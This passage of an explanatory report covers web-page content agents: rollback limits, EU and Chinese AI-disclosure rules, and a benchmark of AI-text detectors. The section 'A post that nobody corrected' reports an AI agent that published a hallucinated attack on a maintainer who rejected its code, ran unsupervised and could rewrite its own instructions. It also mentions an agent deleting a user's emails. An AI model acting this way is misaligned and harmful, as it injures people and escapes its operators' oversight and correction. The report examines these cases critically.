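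Stopping halfway through a job can cause errors too. If the agent stops after updating only one of two pages with the new parking charge, the pages will contradict each other. Publishing both from staging in one step avoids this.

### What reversal cannot undo

Rollback changes only what the museum controls. If the agent publishes 17:00 as the Thursday closing time overnight and the editor restores 19:00 in the morning, any copy a ticket seller or search engine made in the meantime will stay wrong until that company updates it.

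A rollback also can't recall messages. If the museum's newsletter took the wrong closing time from the page at 8 a.m., the only remedy is a second email, which some subscribers won't open. Wen and Ku's system creates a similar problem because it shows web results to the user before adding them to the wiki, so rolling back the wiki page would not correct what the user had already read.

Later edits that rely on a false one are harder to trace. Suppose the agent publishes a false closing time of 17:00, then notices that a guided tour ends at 18:00 and moves it two hours earlier so that it finishes before closing. Restoring the closing time to 19:00 doesn't move the tour back. The log entry for the tour edit also looks sound, because the new time fits the published hours. To find such edits, the software must record which page version each edit relied on. It can then list everything based on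 the false version, and the editor can decide what to reverse.

The museum can limit some of this damage by delaying actions that are hard to reverse. An agent that can edit pages doesn't need permission to send email, and the newsletter can go out at 10 a.m., after the editor has read the night's changes. The ticket seller's software will still copy the page at its scheduled times.

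## Disclosure and responsibility for machine-revised text

Rolling back the Thursday closing time corrects the page, but a visitor who saw 17:00 won't learn that the museum made a mistake, or that no person wrote the time, unless the museum says so. European Union law now sometimes requires publishers to disclose that AI wrote a text.

### The EU's disclosure rule

The EU's AI Act puts this duty on the *deployer*, meaning whoever uses an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. The deployer of the museum's agent is the museum, not the company that trained the model or the web editor who looks after the agent.

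Article 50(4), in the official text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires deployers to disclose that an AI system generated or manipulated text if they publish it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". Apart from an exemption for law enforcement, the only exception is for text that has gone through human review or editorial control and for which a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility.

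In July 2026, the European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on what "published" and "matters of public interest" mean. Text counts as published if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, so a company's internal wiki is exempt. Matters of public interest include public services, health, consumer safety and cultural developments that people might debate. An AI-written storm warning on a weather service's social media profile needs a label unless somebody has reviewed it. A news summary that an assistant shows only to the person who asked for it needs no label, but the same summary could need one if a content agent publishes it.

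The museum's opening hours are probably exempt too, because they are hardly a subject of public debate. A lawyer might argue, though, that a city museum's hours concern a public service. A health department's vaccination advice is clearly covered.

### What applies in December 2026

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, the EU's first substantive amendment to the Act, had entered into force a week earlier. It mainly postponed obligations for many high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment left the wording of Article 50(4) unchanged and gave extra time for only one of Article 50's duties, the machine-readable marking of AI output. That extension ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

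| Duty | Who has it | Applies since |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market before August |
| Disclose deepfakes and AI text on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

National authorities handle most enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

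The provider's machine-readable mark doesn't fulfil the museum's duty, because readers can't see it. It may also be missing from some of an agent's most important edits. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists short sequences of numbers among the outputs that need no mark, and a new closing time is such a sequence.

Deployers don't need to label text they published before 2 August, but they do need to label model-written text they publish later, even if the model wrote it before that date. A page that an agent wrote in July and revised in September would presumably need a label from the date of the revision.

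### The code of practice

In June, the European Commission (2026) published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to label content. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Deployers who don't sign have to show by other means that they comply.

The label must contain the letters "AI" and be visible without a click. It can go above the text, near the headline or in a note at the beginning. The EU offers free icons, including one for "generated" and one for "modified" content. In user tests, versions with a word such as "modified" were easier to notice and understand.

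Signatories that aren't media companies and want to use the exception must have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy names the person or organisation responsible and describes the staff and procedures for review.

One sentence in the code is looser than the Act. It requires a label only for text that has had no human review or editorial control *and* for which no one holds editorial responsibility. Read literally, this would let a publisher avoid the label by naming a responsible person and reviewing nothing. The Act exempts text only if it has had such review or control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The code also states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so relying on that sentence would be unwise.

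### A page revised every hour

Suppose a city's agent updates a page of air-quality advice every hour. The head of environmental health has tested the agent for a month, approved its instructions and sources, and signed a policy accepting responsibility for whatever the agent publishes. Does the page still need a label saying that a machine revises it?

The signature probably satisfies the condition on editorial responsibility, as long as the city also publishes the responsible official's contact details. But the month of testing doesn't satisfy the condition on review. The guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of the content's substance by people with relevant knowledge, who must at least check the facts. Editorial control means somebody exercises the power to approve, alter or reject the text on its substance. The guidelines exclude automated review, superficial approval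 and "the mere existence of an editorial policy".

Reviewing the page once a day doesn't help much either. If an official checks it properly at 9:00 and the agent makes a substantive change at 10:00, the exception covers the page for only that hour, because under the guidelines, text that AI has altered after sign-off counts as AI-generated or manipulated.

On the present reading, approving the system does not count as reviewing the text. The Act refers to text that has undergone "a process of human review", which might include checking only samples, but a sample leaves most of the text unread. The code doesn't require signatories to document each review, but this relaxes only the record-keeping. By their own description, the guidelines are a first interpretation, so the EU's Court of Justice could still take a different view.

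The simplest solution is a permanent label. Alternatively, a city official could write and approve one piece of advice for each pollution level, and ordinary code could display the one that matches the sensor reading. A program that follows fixed rules like this probably isn't an AI system under the Act, and it can't invent advice, though it can still display the wrong advice if the sensor fails.

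### China's labels and newsroom policies

Since September 2025, China has required labels on AI-generated content, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. Services that generate text must add a visible label in or next to the text and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Users who post such content online must declare it. Platforms check the metadata and, depending on the evidence, tell readers that the content is, may be, or is suspected to be AI-generated.

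A user can ask a service for text without the visible label, but then becomes responsible for labelling it, and the service has to keep a record for at least six months. The rules have no equivalent of the EU's exception for reviewed text. This makes them easier to apply to a page that is updated hourly, but a carefully checked article gets the same label as one that nobody has read.

Some news organisations have set themselves stricter rules than the EU's. The New York Times's 2024 principles require editors to review work made with generative AI, and commit the paper to telling readers when it makes substantial use of it. Under the EU's exception, the review alone would usually make disclosure unnecessary. In 2023, the Associated Press told its journalists to treat the output of generative AI as unvetted source material.

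The Associated Press's rules on corrections would also forbid the unmarked edits that content agents commonly make. When the AP corrects a factual error, an editor's note must call the change a correction, not something softer such as "fixes". An agent that replaces 17:00 with 19:00 corrects the page but leaves no such note, so a visitor who read the old time has no reason to look again.

### A post that nobody corrected

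In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. According to 404 Media, the post accused him of "gatekeeping". Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it also contained obvious hallucinations.

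The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same program as the agent that deleted a user's emails. Its setup had much in common with a content agent's, though it wasn't maintaining a reference page. It ran on scheduled reminders, kept a blog and published without approval. Its operator later came forward anonymously and said they had given it very little guidance. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication.

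Nobody can verify that account. Shambaugh found that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in, which suggests that no person was typing. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an agent.

The agent's standing instructions included the line "Don't stand down", but the operator didn't know when it had appeared, because the agent could edit the file. This makes responsibility harder to trace. Others can criticise an operator for choosing to write a combative instruction, but an operator who lets the agent rewrite its instructions may not know what they are. A museum can avoid this by giving its agent read-only access to the saved instruction.

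Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack drafting his own account, then published it on his blog. The agent later posted an apology but left the original post online. The operator also apologised, and The Decoder quoted the message: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." By then the agent had been running for six more days. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and its account on the code-sharing site GitHub became inactive. The target of the post therefore did most of the work of correcting it, with mixed success. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its blog.

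The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. His blog blocks AI systems, so he suspected that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made the quotations up. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, so readers knew whom to blame. The site's statement drew more than 1,300 comments.

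The site made this correction by removing the whole article, which led some readers to conclude that the underlying story was false. Shambaugh asked it to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong. After a rollback, a museum should also state exactly what was wrong, in a note such as "From 2 a.m. to 9 a.m. on 3 November, this page gave the wrong Thursday closing time. The museum closes at 7 p.m. on Thursdays."

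An organisation that publishes under its own name can't easily shift the blame to its software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Labelling content doesn't remove the publisher's responsibility, since the EU's code states that other laws still apply to labelled content.

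### Labels on pages with several authors

The code acknowledges that its labels indicate a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. If the city labels its air-quality page, a correct update and a false one look the same. Readers may be more careful with the page in general, but they can't tell from the label which sentences to doubt.

Mixed authorship makes the label even less informative. If an agent has changed only the parking charge on the visitor page with 200 details, a label on the whole page suggests that AI may also have altered the lift door's width. The code allows publishers to label only the affected part, but after a year of small edits the page could have dozens of labels. It is also unclear how to label a sentence that the agent wrote if the editor then rewrites half of it.

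A version history records these changes more precisely than any label, and provenance records would show where each fact came from. Most visitors just want to know whether the closing time is right, so a line such as "Hours checked against the ticketing system on 1 November" would be more useful to them than the label "AI modified".

Readers also need somewhere to report errors. The guidelines call for public contact details as part of the editorial responsibility a publisher must take on to avoid the label. Article 50(4) doesn't require a publisher that labels its unreviewed text to name anyone. The code encourages signatories to let people report missing or incorrect labels, but this doesn't help readers report factual errors such as a wrong price.

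### Finding AI text without a label

If a publisher doesn't disclose its use of AI, an authority or a website might try to detect it from the writing. In *TSM-Bench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on realistic Wikipedia edits in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Six models wrote new paragraphs, continued paragraphs that people had started, summarised articles and made biased passages neutral. Each machine-written text had a human-written counterpart, so guessing would be right half the time.

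Four ready-made detectors were more than 93% accurate on English articles that GPT-4o had written from a title alone, but only 47% to 73% accurate on its edits. When the model works from an existing article or source, its wording stays closer to a person's, so there are fewer signs of machine writing to detect.

Detectors that the researchers trained on examples of each task did much better. The table compares their average accuracy in English with that of the better of two groups of untrained methods.

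| Editing task | Trained detectors | Untrained methods |
|---|---|---|
| Write a section's first paragraph | 86.8% | 62.7% |
| Continue a person's paragraph | 85.3% | 55.1% |
| Summarise an article | 90.9% | 64.7% |
| Make a biased paragraph neutral | 79.7% | 61.6% |
| Make a biased sentence neutral | 64.0% | 57.1% |

The last row is closest to a content agent's usual work, and trained detectors are least accurate there. Suppose a model wrote 50 of 1,000 edited sentences, and a detector correctly classifies 64% of the machine-written sentences and 64% of the human-written ones. It will flag 32 of the 50 machine-written sentences, along with 342 that people wrote. A detector also has no style to analyze in an edit that only replaces €4 with €5.

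The trained detectors also had an advantage a website wouldn't have, because their training examples came from the same task and model as the test. When Quaremba and colleagues trained a detector on one task and tested it on the others, accuracy in English averaged 72.1% at best and was close to chance for two of the tasks. Training on generic articles also worked poorly, partly because the detector relied on formatting symbols. All six models are now old, and the results don't show whether newer ones would be easier or harder to detect.

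Even a perfect detector wouldn't be enough to enforce the EU's rule. It could show that a model wrote the air-quality advice, but not whether an official had checked the facts before publication. The authority would have to ask the city. The city's best evidence would be a record of who reviewed each version, but the code doesn't require it to keep one.
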